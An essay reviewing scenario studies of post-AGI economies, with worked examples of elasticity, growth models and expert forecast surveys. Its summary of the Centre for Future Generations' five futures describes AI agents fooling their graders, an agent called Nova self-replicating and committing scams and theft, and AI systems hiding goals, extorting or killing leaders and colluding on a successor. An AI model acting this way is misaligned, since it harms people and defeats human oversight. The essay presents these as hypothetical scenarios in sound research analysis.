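# Economies after artificial general intelligence: how scenario studies judge the gains and dangers of human-AI cooperation

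## Terms needed to read a post-AGI scenario

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Nobody has data on an economy that such systems have reshaped, so economists assume a level of AI capability and work out how it would affect output, pay, and the balance of power between people who own the machines and people who live by their work. These consequences make up a scenario.

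Published scenarios disagree widely, from a slight lift in growth to an economic upheaval. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026)

 traces the spread to differing assumptions about how many tasks AI can take over, how far it complements human work, how fast firms adopt it and reorganise, and whether it speeds up innovation. A few technical terms carry most of those assumptions.

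### AGI and transformative AI

Transformative AI is a higher standard than AGI. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define it as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, so that firms could automate human labour completely. They cite evidence that today's models already qualify as AGI, but hold that the transformation has not happened. They attribute the delay to slow adoption and to the investment and reorganisation that firms need before a new technology yields returns. By their definitions, an economy can be "post-AGI" and still look much like the economy before AGI.

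*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Its own definition of AGI requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work. It defines transformative AI by its effects, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some forecasters translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Such a definition needs care, because it makes the claim that transformative AI would speed up growth true by definition.

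A paper's title can also suggest more automation than its scenarios include. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, stops well short of full automation. In its most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

Sarma and colleagues also separate three dates that people often treat as one when discussing AGI: when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when its effects on the economy become measurable. Electrification raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag may not apply to AGI, but the distinction still does. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs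 until 2045 could both be right.

### Why economists turned to scenarios

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, usually with a probability. A scenario describes what would follow from a starting assumption, and it doesn't need a probability. It can be useful even to someone who doubts the assumption, provided the steps from assumption to result are sound.

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, published in the IMF's magazine, the economist Anton Korinek (2023) argued for scenario planning. He reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, while other researchers were sceptical. Their disagreement about dates reflected a deeper one about whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit. If it has none, workers can keep moving to harder tasks as machines take the easier ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution.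 If there is a limit, machines may eventually pass it.

Because no single path could be relied on, Korinek proposed three: business as usual, AGI within twenty years, and AGI within five. He argued that governments should test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against each path and reform whatever would fail. He called the results an "illustration of possibilities" and put the chance of each path above 10 percent, which leaves nearly 70 percent of the probability unassigned. Both AGI paths end with AI able to do all human work, which Growiec and colleagues would call transformative AI.

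The IMF has since taken up the method. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in December 2025 at which about fifty participants assumed rapid progress in AI and compared slow with fast adoption. The organisers concluded that policymakers cannot count on any single "baseline" future, yet they called the slow-adoption scenario the "baseline". In Korinek's article, the "baseline" was AGI in twenty years, so readers cannot infer a scenario's assumptions from that label alone.

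Holding capability fixed in this way is useful because it isolates the main source of experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about the pace of AI progress. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describe taking this approach when they asked a group of economists to suppose the technology exists and work out what follows in their own fields.

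A scenario without probabilities is not enough to determine how much a government should spend preparing for it. Sarma and colleagues respond with a comparison to defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible and grave contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. This approach helps in choosing what to prepare for, but it is less useful to a finance ministry that must divide one budget among several contingencies.

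### Output, pay and substitution

A *production function* is a rule that gives the output for any quantities of inputs. The standard inputs are labour and capital. Capital traditionally means equipment and buildings, but in models of AI it also includes compute, the computing hardware and running time that AI systems use. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey for readers outside economics, adds the usual assumption of constant returns, which means that doubling every input doubles output.

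In a competitive market, each input, such as labour or capital, earns its *marginal product*, the extra output that one more unit of it brings. A firm that paid workers less would lose them to a rival willing to pay more. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to pay for work, about 60 percent in the United States today according to Korinek and colleagues. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital. Wages can rise even as the labour share falls, if total output grows enough.

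How the slices change depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces another. The elasticity is 2 if a 1 percent fall in one input's price relative to the other leads buyers to use 2 percent more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes when they become cheap. At the opposite extreme, buyers of perfect substitutes choose only the cheaper one.

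When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, they are complements, and an input that becomes more plentiful earns a smaller share of income. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which took up a smaller part of people's incomes as it grew abundant. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and the plentiful one gains share, as factory goods did against handmade ones.

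Complements create *bottlenecks*, essential inputs or tasks that grow slowly and so limit total output. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer user now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive.

### A worked example with two inputs

Take an economy that makes one product from human work, H, and AI input, A. A common formula keeps the elasticity constant:

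Y = (½H^ρ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output and ρ equals (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity. Both inputs start at 100 units, which gives an output of 100 in every case. AI then increases tenfold to 1,000 units while human work stays at 100.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (½/H + ½/A). Output rises to 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0005), or about 182. With perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and output is half of 100 plus half of 1,000, or 550. The table includes two cases in between and assumes that each input earns its marginal product.

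| Elasticity between human work and AI | Output after AI grows tenfold | Human share of income | Total human pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point, any elasticity | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 182 | 91% | 165 |
| 1 | 316 | 50% | 158 |
| 2 (imperfect substitutes) | 433 | 24% | 104 |
| Perfect substitutes | 550 | 9% | 50 |

If human work and AI are complements, human work becomes the scarce input and its pay more than triples. AI's total earnings fall from 50 to about 17, even though there is ten times as much AI. If the two are perfect substitutes, output is three times as large as in the complements case, but human pay does not change.

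Adding more AI does not turn the first case into the last. At an elasticity of 0.5, output cannot exceed 200 however much AI the economy adds, because human work is fixed at 100 units. Growiec and colleagues therefore model the arrival of transformative AI as a change in the elasticity itself, with human and AI cognitive work switching from complements to substitutes.

The gain in output also depends on the starting weights. If AI had begun with a weight of 5 percent instead of 50, the tenfold increase would raise output by less than 5 percent with complements and by 45 percent with perfect substitutes.

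In the row for an elasticity of 2, human pay doubles even though the inputs are substitutes. This can be confusing because economists sometimes call two inputs complements whenever more of one raises the marginal product of the other, and Trammell and Korinek use the word this way in setting out their production function. In that weaker sense, every case in the table except perfect substitutes involves complements. Readers need to know which sense a writer means by saying that AI "complements" workers, because at any elasticity above 1 a growing supply of AI lowers the human share of income, even where human pay rises.

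A scenario may also contain several elasticities. Growiec and colleagues first combine human and AI thinking into one cognitive input, then combine that input with physical capital, which complements it. Even if AI could replace every human thinker, output would still depend on the supply of computers and robots. Korinek and colleagues model individual pieces of work, such as one contract review. A person or a machine can do all of any one piece, but the elasticity between different pieces is 0.5.

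That figure traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that other estimates range from below 1 to above it. For labour and capital as a whole, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in the later edition of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put today's elasticity at no more than 1. All these estimates come from economies in which machines could not do most human work, so they are better evidence about the next few years than about an economy with transformative AI.

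### Three meanings of cooperation

Writers on AI and the economy use "cooperation" for three different relationships.

In production, AI cooperates with people when it complements their work. Jones gives the example of a computer that can very quickly invert a matrix, a standard step in statistics, while a person must still decide which matrix to invert. Fast calculation makes the person's choice more valuable. Cooperation in this sense requires nothing more, so the computer needs no goals or social skills.

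An AI system can work somewhat like a colleague inside an organisation. Sarma and colleagues produced their RAND report this way. The researchers supplied outlines, language models wrote most of the prose, and the researchers checked and revised it over dozens of rounds, removing invented citations and outdated facts. They judged that this let a small team work faster and more thoroughly, though they describe no comparison with a team working without AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models such teams of people and AI systems across whole firms.

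The third meaning is exchange, in which an AI system with goals of its own gives something up and receives something that serves those goals. Selling a used car to a buyer's AI agent comes close, but the agent spends its owner's money and the owner gets the car. Agrawal and colleagues' volume includes work by Hadfield and Koh on economies in which AI agents act as autonomous participants.

Evidence about one of these relationships does not carry over to the others. The RAND project shows why good teamwork is weak evidence about elasticities, since the models replaced human drafting while increasing the need for human checking. Whether such a team ends up employing more or fewer people depends on the balance between those effects and on how much more work clients want when reports become cheaper. Complementarity is not evidence of teamwork either, because a matrix routine can be an excellent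 complement without acting as a colleague.

A production function assigns income to AI but does not describe the AI's goals. Ordinarily, that income belongs to the system's owners. Growiec and colleagues observe that gains autonomous AI keeps for itself have the same effect on inequality within a country as gains that go to foreigners. Two economies could therefore have the same output and elasticities but very different incomes for their people.

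Another reason good conduct at work is weak evidence about exchange is that an AI office assistant has little to bargain with if its employer can switch it off or replace it. A system that could earn its own income or refuse a job would have a different disagreement point, which in economics means what each party gets if bargaining fails. Even a willing trading partner may offer worsening terms. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that horses have always had a comparative advantage over people in some tasks, meaning they give up less other work than people do to perform them, and that the combustion engine still destroyed much of their economic value.

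## Comparing the scenario studies

The results of scenario studies are rarely comparable. One study gives unemployment in 2030, another gives the size of the economy in 2045, and another describes a world run by machines. Their assumptions are easier to compare. Four assumptions largely determine what a study can find: what the AI can do, how many years the scenario covers, who owns the AI, and whether the AI is allowed to act on its own.

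### Four choices behind a study

The AI capabilities assumed in the studies range from help with office work to the replacement of all human labour. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) charts world output per person in five published futures, including modest growth, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, and human extinction. It attributes the spread largely to different assumptions about capability. AI researchers expect AGI, most economists do not, and the lowest estimates cover only what recent models such as GPT-4 can do.

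The time horizon determines which effects have time to appear. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2025), runs to 2045, long enough for AI researchers to grow in number and speed up invention. Growiec and colleagues order their scenarios by capability instead of date. AI starts as a tool, then automates some essential tasks, and finally all of them.

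The income from the machines goes to whoever owns them. Growiec and colleagues track whether those owners are residents, foreigners or the AI itself, while Sytsma tracks only total output.

An AI that needs no supervision is not necessarily free to act in its own interest. It can work alone for days and still pursue only its owner's aims, as the agents in Sytsma's "Agent World" do. These agents replace workers and copy themselves, but Sytsma counts everything they produce as a benefit to the human economy, so they have nothing to trade for themselves.

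### The main studies side by side

The table applies these choices to three economic models and two narratives, which give a timeline of events instead of solving equations. *Advanced AI*, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), describes five futures and was written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), is a story in which AI takes over AI research while the United States and China race each other. In one ending, the AI exterminates humanity. In the other, developers slow down and regain control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

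| Study | Assumptions | Gains represented | Harms represented | Harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues: modest, substantial and extreme change | To 2030. AI does a growing share of cognitive work. Income goes to workers and owners of capital. AI has no goals of its own. | Higher output, more research, better pay outside office work | Weaker pay in office work, unemployment, a smaller labour share | Catastrophe, political conflict, financial disruption, job losses to robots |
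| Sytsma: Tool World and Agent World | To 2045. Tools assist people; agents can replace them. AI is safe and its output benefits people. | Faster growth, far more research | None inside the model; Sytsma separately works out how valuable the safety of Tool World would have to be | Catastrophe, war, unemployment during the transition, unequal incomes |
| Growiec and colleagues: from tool to AI-run economy | No dates. Residents, foreigners or AI may own the machines. The main conclusions assume aligned AI. | Faster growth | A smaller labour share, concentrated ownership, income lost to foreign or AI owners | Catastrophe from unaligned AI, conflict over property |
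| Özcan and colleagues: five futures | Mostly to 2029–2032. Progress is gradual or fast, and few or many actors lead it. In one future AI may have its own goals. | Cheap tools, scientific breakthroughs, faster growth, more leisure | Job losses, concentrated power, cyberattacks, war, loss of control | Calculated losses of pay and income |
| *AI 2027* | AI automates AI research by 2027 during an international race. AI may have its own goals. | Rapid scientific and industrial progress | Job losses, concentrated power, loss of control, extinction | Calculated losses of pay and income |

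Three gains recur across the studies. Output grows faster because AI adds to the work an economy can do. Goods and services become cheaper where AI lowers the cost of producing them. Research also speeds up, although Korinek and colleagues expect little gain from this before 2030 because physical tasks would still slow researchers down.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Every study assumes that AI does valuable work, and some extra growth almost follows from that assumption. The two narratives are also not independent, since Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland advised on the Centre's five futures.

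The recurring harms are lost pay, concentrated ownership, loss of control over AI, and catastrophes such as war or extinction. The economic models cover only lost pay and concentrated ownership, and Sytsma's growth model includes neither. Loss of control and catastrophe appear only in the narratives.

### What the models take for granted

That division comes more from method than from judgements about risk. A model in which each input earns its marginal product assumes that the law protects property, buyers honour contracts and machines obey their owners.

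Sytsma calls safe, aligned advanced AI "unproven" but assumes it to measure the economic gains separately. Sytsma concedes that this assumption could mislead if AI agents developed interests at odds with human welfare or kept the returns from their work, and adds that unreliable alignment would strengthen the case for restricting AI to tools.

*GATE* (2025) is a model that links investment in AI to automation and growth. It solves for the plan that a benevolent planner would choose to maximise the consumption of one representative person. Conflict cannot arise in this model because there are no rival owners and the planner has no reason to cheat.

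A model with no variable for conflict gives the same results whether conflict is likely or not, so its results are not evidence that conflict is unlikely. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their omissions, including catastrophic risks and political economy, could matter in any of their scenarios. A Gizmodo writer still objected that the outcomes missing from their chart were probably as noteworthy as those on it, which is a fair warning to anyone who sees only the chart. Economists can model such dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, combines growth with existential risk.

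Environmental damage is another gap. O'Neill and colleagues argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment even if technology became more efficient, because producers tend to use efficiency gains to make more.

### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

Özcan and colleagues place their scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of advanced AI development. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, which involves listing the main uncertainties, assigning each several possible values and looking for combinations that are consistent. Each scenario starts in mid-2025 and splits into two endings.

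In *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data, AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them, and investors lose patience. In one ending, a last giant training run disappoints and AI shares collapse, but cheap, modest tools spread widely by 2029. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks the model's safeguards, and hackers use the altered versions to overwhelm small firms and local governments.

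In *Big AI*, agents are capable but still need human oversight, and a handful of American firms control chips, cloud computing and distribution. In the milder ending, a European developer and open models give dissatisfied customers an alternative. Small businesses that adopt agents flourish, while many office workers struggle. In the harsher ending, five firms quietly divide the market between them, and American companies halt services across the EU when Brussels refuses to give way on regulation.

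*Diplomacy* centers on an accident involving an AI agent called Nova. A user tells Nova to make fast profits from cryptocurrency trading. It copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft, before its developer and the US government shut the copies down. The United States and China later agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models. In the hopeful ending, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems, and a treaty licenses developers and distributes the revenue from a 25 percent AI tax. In the other ending, newer models no longer reason in readable text and safety research falls behind. By 2031 both governments run powerful research agents in classified facilities, each hoping to gain an advantage before the pause comes up for review.

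In *Arms race*, the United States and China treat AI as a military asset, and neither can verify what the other is building. China steals American models, then proposes a pause on military AI, which the United States rejects as unverifiable. The scenario has two endings, which depend on how China moves against Taiwan. If Chinese troops land there, automated command systems retaliate within seconds and both sides strike data centres. If the Chinese navy blockades the island, a nuclear standoff leads to an uneasy truce, with outside auditors in the data centres and the EU as a third power.

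In *Take-off*, people hand AI development over to AI. By 2030 AI systems run whole organisations, and people mostly approve their recommendations. In one ending, growth reaches double digits, most countries pay a basic income, and the systems still largely serve human welfare, though they sometimes divert resources to mathematics. In the other, most of the advanced systems have been hiding goals of their own. In 2032 they kill or extort political and business leaders, then negotiate with one another and build a joint successor to pursue a weighted compromise among their aims.

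That compromise is between AI systems with different goals, and humans have no part in it. People survive in enclaves because a few of the systems still sympathise with them. The story also shows why a study's time horizon matters. In 2030 the economy is booming and the AI appears to behave well in both endings, so a study that stopped there would count both as successes.

The concentration axis has a counterpart in RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), which describes eight geopolitical scenarios. Centralised AGI development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s", while decentralised development strengthens its rivals in "Cold War 2". In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. But concentrated development does not require concentrated ownership, since the company that builds the strongest AI could have millions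 of shareholders.

The detail in such stories helps policymakers find decisions that could change the outcome, such as whether outside researchers may inspect unreleased models. It also makes each story less likely to come true as written. If a story depends on ten events, and each has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 percent. The growth rates in the five futures are illustrations too, since the Centre made numerical projections only for training compute and the automation of AI research.

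Some of the dates in the scenarios have now passed. In *Plateau*, AI progress levels off by late 2026, but this has not happened. Growiec and colleagues, writing in September 2026, report that AI quickly masters new benchmarks and that the length of the tasks it can reliably complete doubles every seven months.

### Attaching probabilities

The web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* calls futures without disruption "unlikely" but gives no probability for them. Karger and colleagues collected probability estimates for scenarios in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on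 average to answer the questions.

Respondents read three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. Under slow progress, AI assists people and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario, then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario.

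The median overall forecast was 2.5 percent annual growth to 2030, with almost no difference between the groups. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2 percent.

A rough calculation shows how the scenarios add up to that figure. Economists on average gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Their median growth forecasts for the three cases were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent. Weighting each forecast by its probability gives:

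0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 percent

Medians combine this way only approximately. Rapid progress carries about a seventh of the weight, so the overall forecast is a poor guide to what economists expect if it happens. The next table gives the median answers conditional on rapid progress, with the two groups of AI specialists combined, as Karger and colleagues report them.

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–29 | Annual growth, 2045–49 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 |
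|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI industry and policy specialists | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

At the start of 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were working or looking for work. Economists expect this rate to fall by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. If AI progresses rapidly, economists also expect the labour share to fall from about 55 percent to 45 percent by 2050, while the AI specialists expect it to fall to 40 percent. The richest tenth of households held 71.2 percent of wealth in 2023.

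These are large changes, but the United States has seen comparable growth and inequality before. Economists' reasons for not expecting a sharper break with the past included slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. They were far from certain, however. Their 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress ran from 1 to 7 percent a year, according to the summary by Karger and colleagues.

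Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has much faster growth, even though AI takes over only cognitive work. This is partly because Korinek and colleagues specified how much work AI would actually perform, while Karger and colleagues specified what AI could do and let respondents assume that firms would be slow to use it.

Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in experts' answers and found that they disagree mainly about AI's economic effects. In economists' growth forecasts for 2030, differences over what would follow from a given level of AI progress made up about 16 percent of the total variance. Differences over the odds of rapid progress made up 0.3 percent, and the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. O'Neill and colleagues instead trace the spread of estimates to AI capability, but they compared published studies that assume very different AI, whereas Karger and colleagues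 asked everyone about the same three cases.

The 0.3 percent figure probably understates disagreement about capability. The calculation merges slow and moderate progress into one case, so it counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. People may also have pictured different machines when they read the same description.

Respondents saw historical data prominently on screen, which may have biased their forecasts towards past values. The probabilities may also be out of date. In February 2026, members of a separate expert panel rated rapid progress as more likely, although their economic forecasts were much the same.

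Karger and colleagues did not ask for the probability of war or loss of control, but some economists mentioned existential risk and social unrest in their written answers as possible drags on growth. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of computer scientists saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A government cannot directly compare those odds with the growth forecasts, because the two surveys covered different people and questions, and the respondents may have had different kinds of AI in mind.

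## Estimating growth when AI is a tool and when it is a worker

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the American economy to grow about 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Some growth models give much higher figures for similar AI. In those models, growth comes largely from new ideas, and AI can produce them.

### Why growth depends on researchers

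An economy can grow by adding machines, but each extra machine per worker adds less than the last. In Sytsma's equation for RAND's Tool World, doubling all physical capital raises output by only 27 percent if the workforce and technology stay the same. Long-run growth in income per person therefore has to come from ideas for better products and methods. An idea such as a better tractor design can help every farm, while an extra tractor helps only one.

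The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged, according to the Economic Innovation Group's essay *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. If people discover ideas, more researchers should have meant faster growth. The usual explanation is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and their successors have more to learn before they can add anything.

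A single equation can hold both effects:

Growth rate of knowledge = λ × R ÷ A^φ

Here R is research effort, A is the stock of knowledge, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is a constant chosen so that the starting growth rate matches the data. Sytsma sets φ at 0.45, citing research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort must rise by 37 percent each time knowledge doubles to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. With a fixed number of researchers, discoveries would continue, but the growth of knowledge would slow. Steady growth therefore requires a research workforce that keeps expanding, but population eventually limits its size.

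In Sytsma's printed equation, additions to knowledge get larger as A grows, but according to the accompanying explanation, they get harder to make. The version above follows the explanation. This step is worth checking when rebuilding the model.

### What changes when researchers can be copied

Raising and training a human researcher takes decades. An AI researcher is software, so a laboratory that has one can run as many copies as its compute allows. This creates a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more compute, the compute runs more AI researchers, and their ideas raise output again. Research effort can then grow with the economy instead of the population.

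AI workers create another feedback loop, which does not require new ideas. If machines can do all the work, doubling the machines and compute doubles output, and the extra output can be used to build more of both. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation of production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone.

Copying AI researchers could even avoid part of the historical decline in research productivity, because each copy would be as able as the original. Sytsma cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the average human researcher's ability fell by about 48 percent as the profession expanded, which could explain roughly half of the measured decline.

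On the other hand, a million copies may not do a million times as much research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI considers this implausible but still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, perhaps a delayed one. Sytsma assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, which is an especially generous version of the standard assumption.

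It is also unclear what counts as one AI researcher. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples that may reach only the low branches. A thousand such robots would clear those branches sooner but reach no higher. The comparison describes the agents of early 2026, and better agents could reach more of the tree. But a growth model that counts every copy as a full researcher assumes they can reach all of it.

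### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma wanted to quantify a debate often conducted in general terms. The physicist Max Tegmark favours AI that remains a controllable tool, while the essayist Gwern argues that agents will outperform tools and be more economically efficient. Sytsma's model compares the two extremes from 2025 to 2045.

Output in Agent World follows this equation:

Output = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65

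K is physical capital, A is technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI workers. The term ω is how much one AI worker produces compared with one person. Adding H and ωN makes people and AI perfect substitutes. In Tool World, N is zero, so AI can raise output only by helping human researchers improve A.

In Sytsma's model, the number of AI workers depends on how much compute the economy has and how many agents each unit of compute can run. Compute gets 15 percent cheaper every year until it costs 1 percent of its 2025 price. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help create more agents. Sytsma represents this by letting each unit of compute run more agents as the price of compute falls.

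AI tools multiply the output of human researchers by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 1.9. In Agent World, AI researchers instead join the human ones, and each produces as many ideas as 1 to 20 people. The model excludes AI workers that are less productive than people, although Sytsma acknowledges that existing systems may be less productive.

No economy has had AI workers of this kind, so most of the AI inputs are guesses within wide ranges. The evidence ratings in the table are Sytsma's own.

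| Input | Range | Evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| Share of GDP invested in compute | 0.3–10% | Limited |
| Boost from tools to a human researcher's output | 10–90% | Limited |
| AI workers per unit of compute | 0.00001–0.01 | No direct evidence |
| Output of one AI worker, compared with a person | 1–10 times | No direct evidence |
| Ideas from one AI researcher, compared with a person | 1–20 times | No direct evidence |
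| First year in which agents can multiply themselves | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |

Sytsma then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 1,000 times with a different combination of inputs drawn at random from the ranges each time. A sampling method spread the draws across every range. The share of runs with a given result is not the probability of that result, because nobody knows how likely the inputs are.

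### What the simulations found

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. The median gap was 2.6 points.

| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Average size in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Sytsma's report variously describes Agent World in 2045 as 3.6 times the size of Tool World, "three times" larger, or "nearly four times" larger. The results support 3.6, since the exact average is 3.55.

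Even that figure is misleading as a description of a typical run. If Agent World grew at 5.8 percent for 20 years and Tool World at 2.0 percent, Agent World would end up only about 2.1 times as large:

1.058^20 ÷ 1.020^20 ≈ 3.09 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.1

Agent World would need to grow by about 8.7 percent a year to reach a ratio of 3.55. The average is higher than the growth rates suggest because compounding gives the fastest runs far more weight.

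Ten imaginary runs show how this happens. In nine of them, Agent World grows 2.6 points faster and ends up about 1.7 times as large as Tool World. In the tenth, it grows 14.6 points faster and ends up about 15 times as large. The average gap is 3.8 points and the median is 2.6, as in Sytsma's results, but the average size ratio is 3.0, and half of that comes from the tenth run.

In Sytsma's most extreme runs, Agent World was several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would add 1.0 to the average across all 1,000 runs. The median growth rates imply a ratio of about 1.7, which is a better guide than the average to a typical Agent World. Assessing the risk of extreme outcomes requires looking at the whole distribution.

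To find out which inputs mattered most, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap from them, then shuffled the values of one input at a time. An input mattered more if shuffling it made the predictions worse. The number of AI workers per unit of compute mattered most, and the share of GDP invested in compute was also highly important. Both determine how many AI workers the economy can run.

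This makes the average fragile. The range for AI workers per unit of compute spans a factor of a thousand, and Sytsma has no direct evidence for any part of it. If a simulation spreads its draws evenly between 0.00001 and 0.01, nine in ten will be above 0.001, compared with one in three if it gives each tenfold step an equal chance. The first method therefore produces many more cases in which AI workers need little compute.

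Tool World grew faster in about 2 percent of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year on average. In these runs, compute was scarce and the agents were inefficient. The printed equations suggest a reason. AI tools boost human researchers only in Tool World, so having a few weak agents could be worse than having none.

Sytsma also found that growth surged in runs where AI agents made up at least 90 percent of researchers. By 2045, annual growth in these runs was more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points higher than in Tool World, depending on which part of the report one reads. Sytsma infers that partial adoption of AI researchers may bring only a fraction of the benefit. But the share of AI researchers is high in these runs because AI is abundant, which would also make AI workers plentiful in production. Comparing the runs therefore cannot show how much growth a country would gain from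 automating more of its research alone.

### How much of the gap is assumed

Sytsma calls Agent World's lead "unsurprising" because the model defines Tool World as limited by the human population. The tools give researchers a one-off boost and never improve after that, so growth rises at first, then the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. If the tools instead became 10 percent more useful every year, Tool World's research effort could grow much faster than its population.

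Tools in the model also don't directly help workers outside research. A program that helps an accountant finish twice as many tax returns raises output only if it also leads to new ideas. Sytsma considers an economy where agents do some jobs and people do the rest more likely than either extreme.

The 3.8-point gap is therefore between AI that people can multiply, limited only by its cost, and AI that can never work alone. It does not measure what a government would lose by restricting some uses of agents. Sytsma does use the gap to calculate a price for forgoing agents altogether, of 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP.

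### Will growth explode?

Economists call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising. If it rises fast enough, output in the model becomes infinite at a particular date. Economists call this a singularity. A real economy would run into physical limits first, so the model must stop being accurate before that date.

A simple equation shows where the threshold lies:

Growth rate of output = g × Y^(Φ − 1)

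Y is output, starting at 1, and g is the initial growth rate. Φ measures the strength of the feedback from output to further growth. If Φ is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If Φ is below 1, the growth rate falls. If Φ is above 1, the growth rate rises until output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ [(Φ − 1) × g] years.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that automating research could push the economy past the threshold for explosive growth. In their model, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity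 within six years.

The main objection is that production and research both contain bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation. They accepted that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research, but argued that a few essential tasks that still needed people could hold it back.

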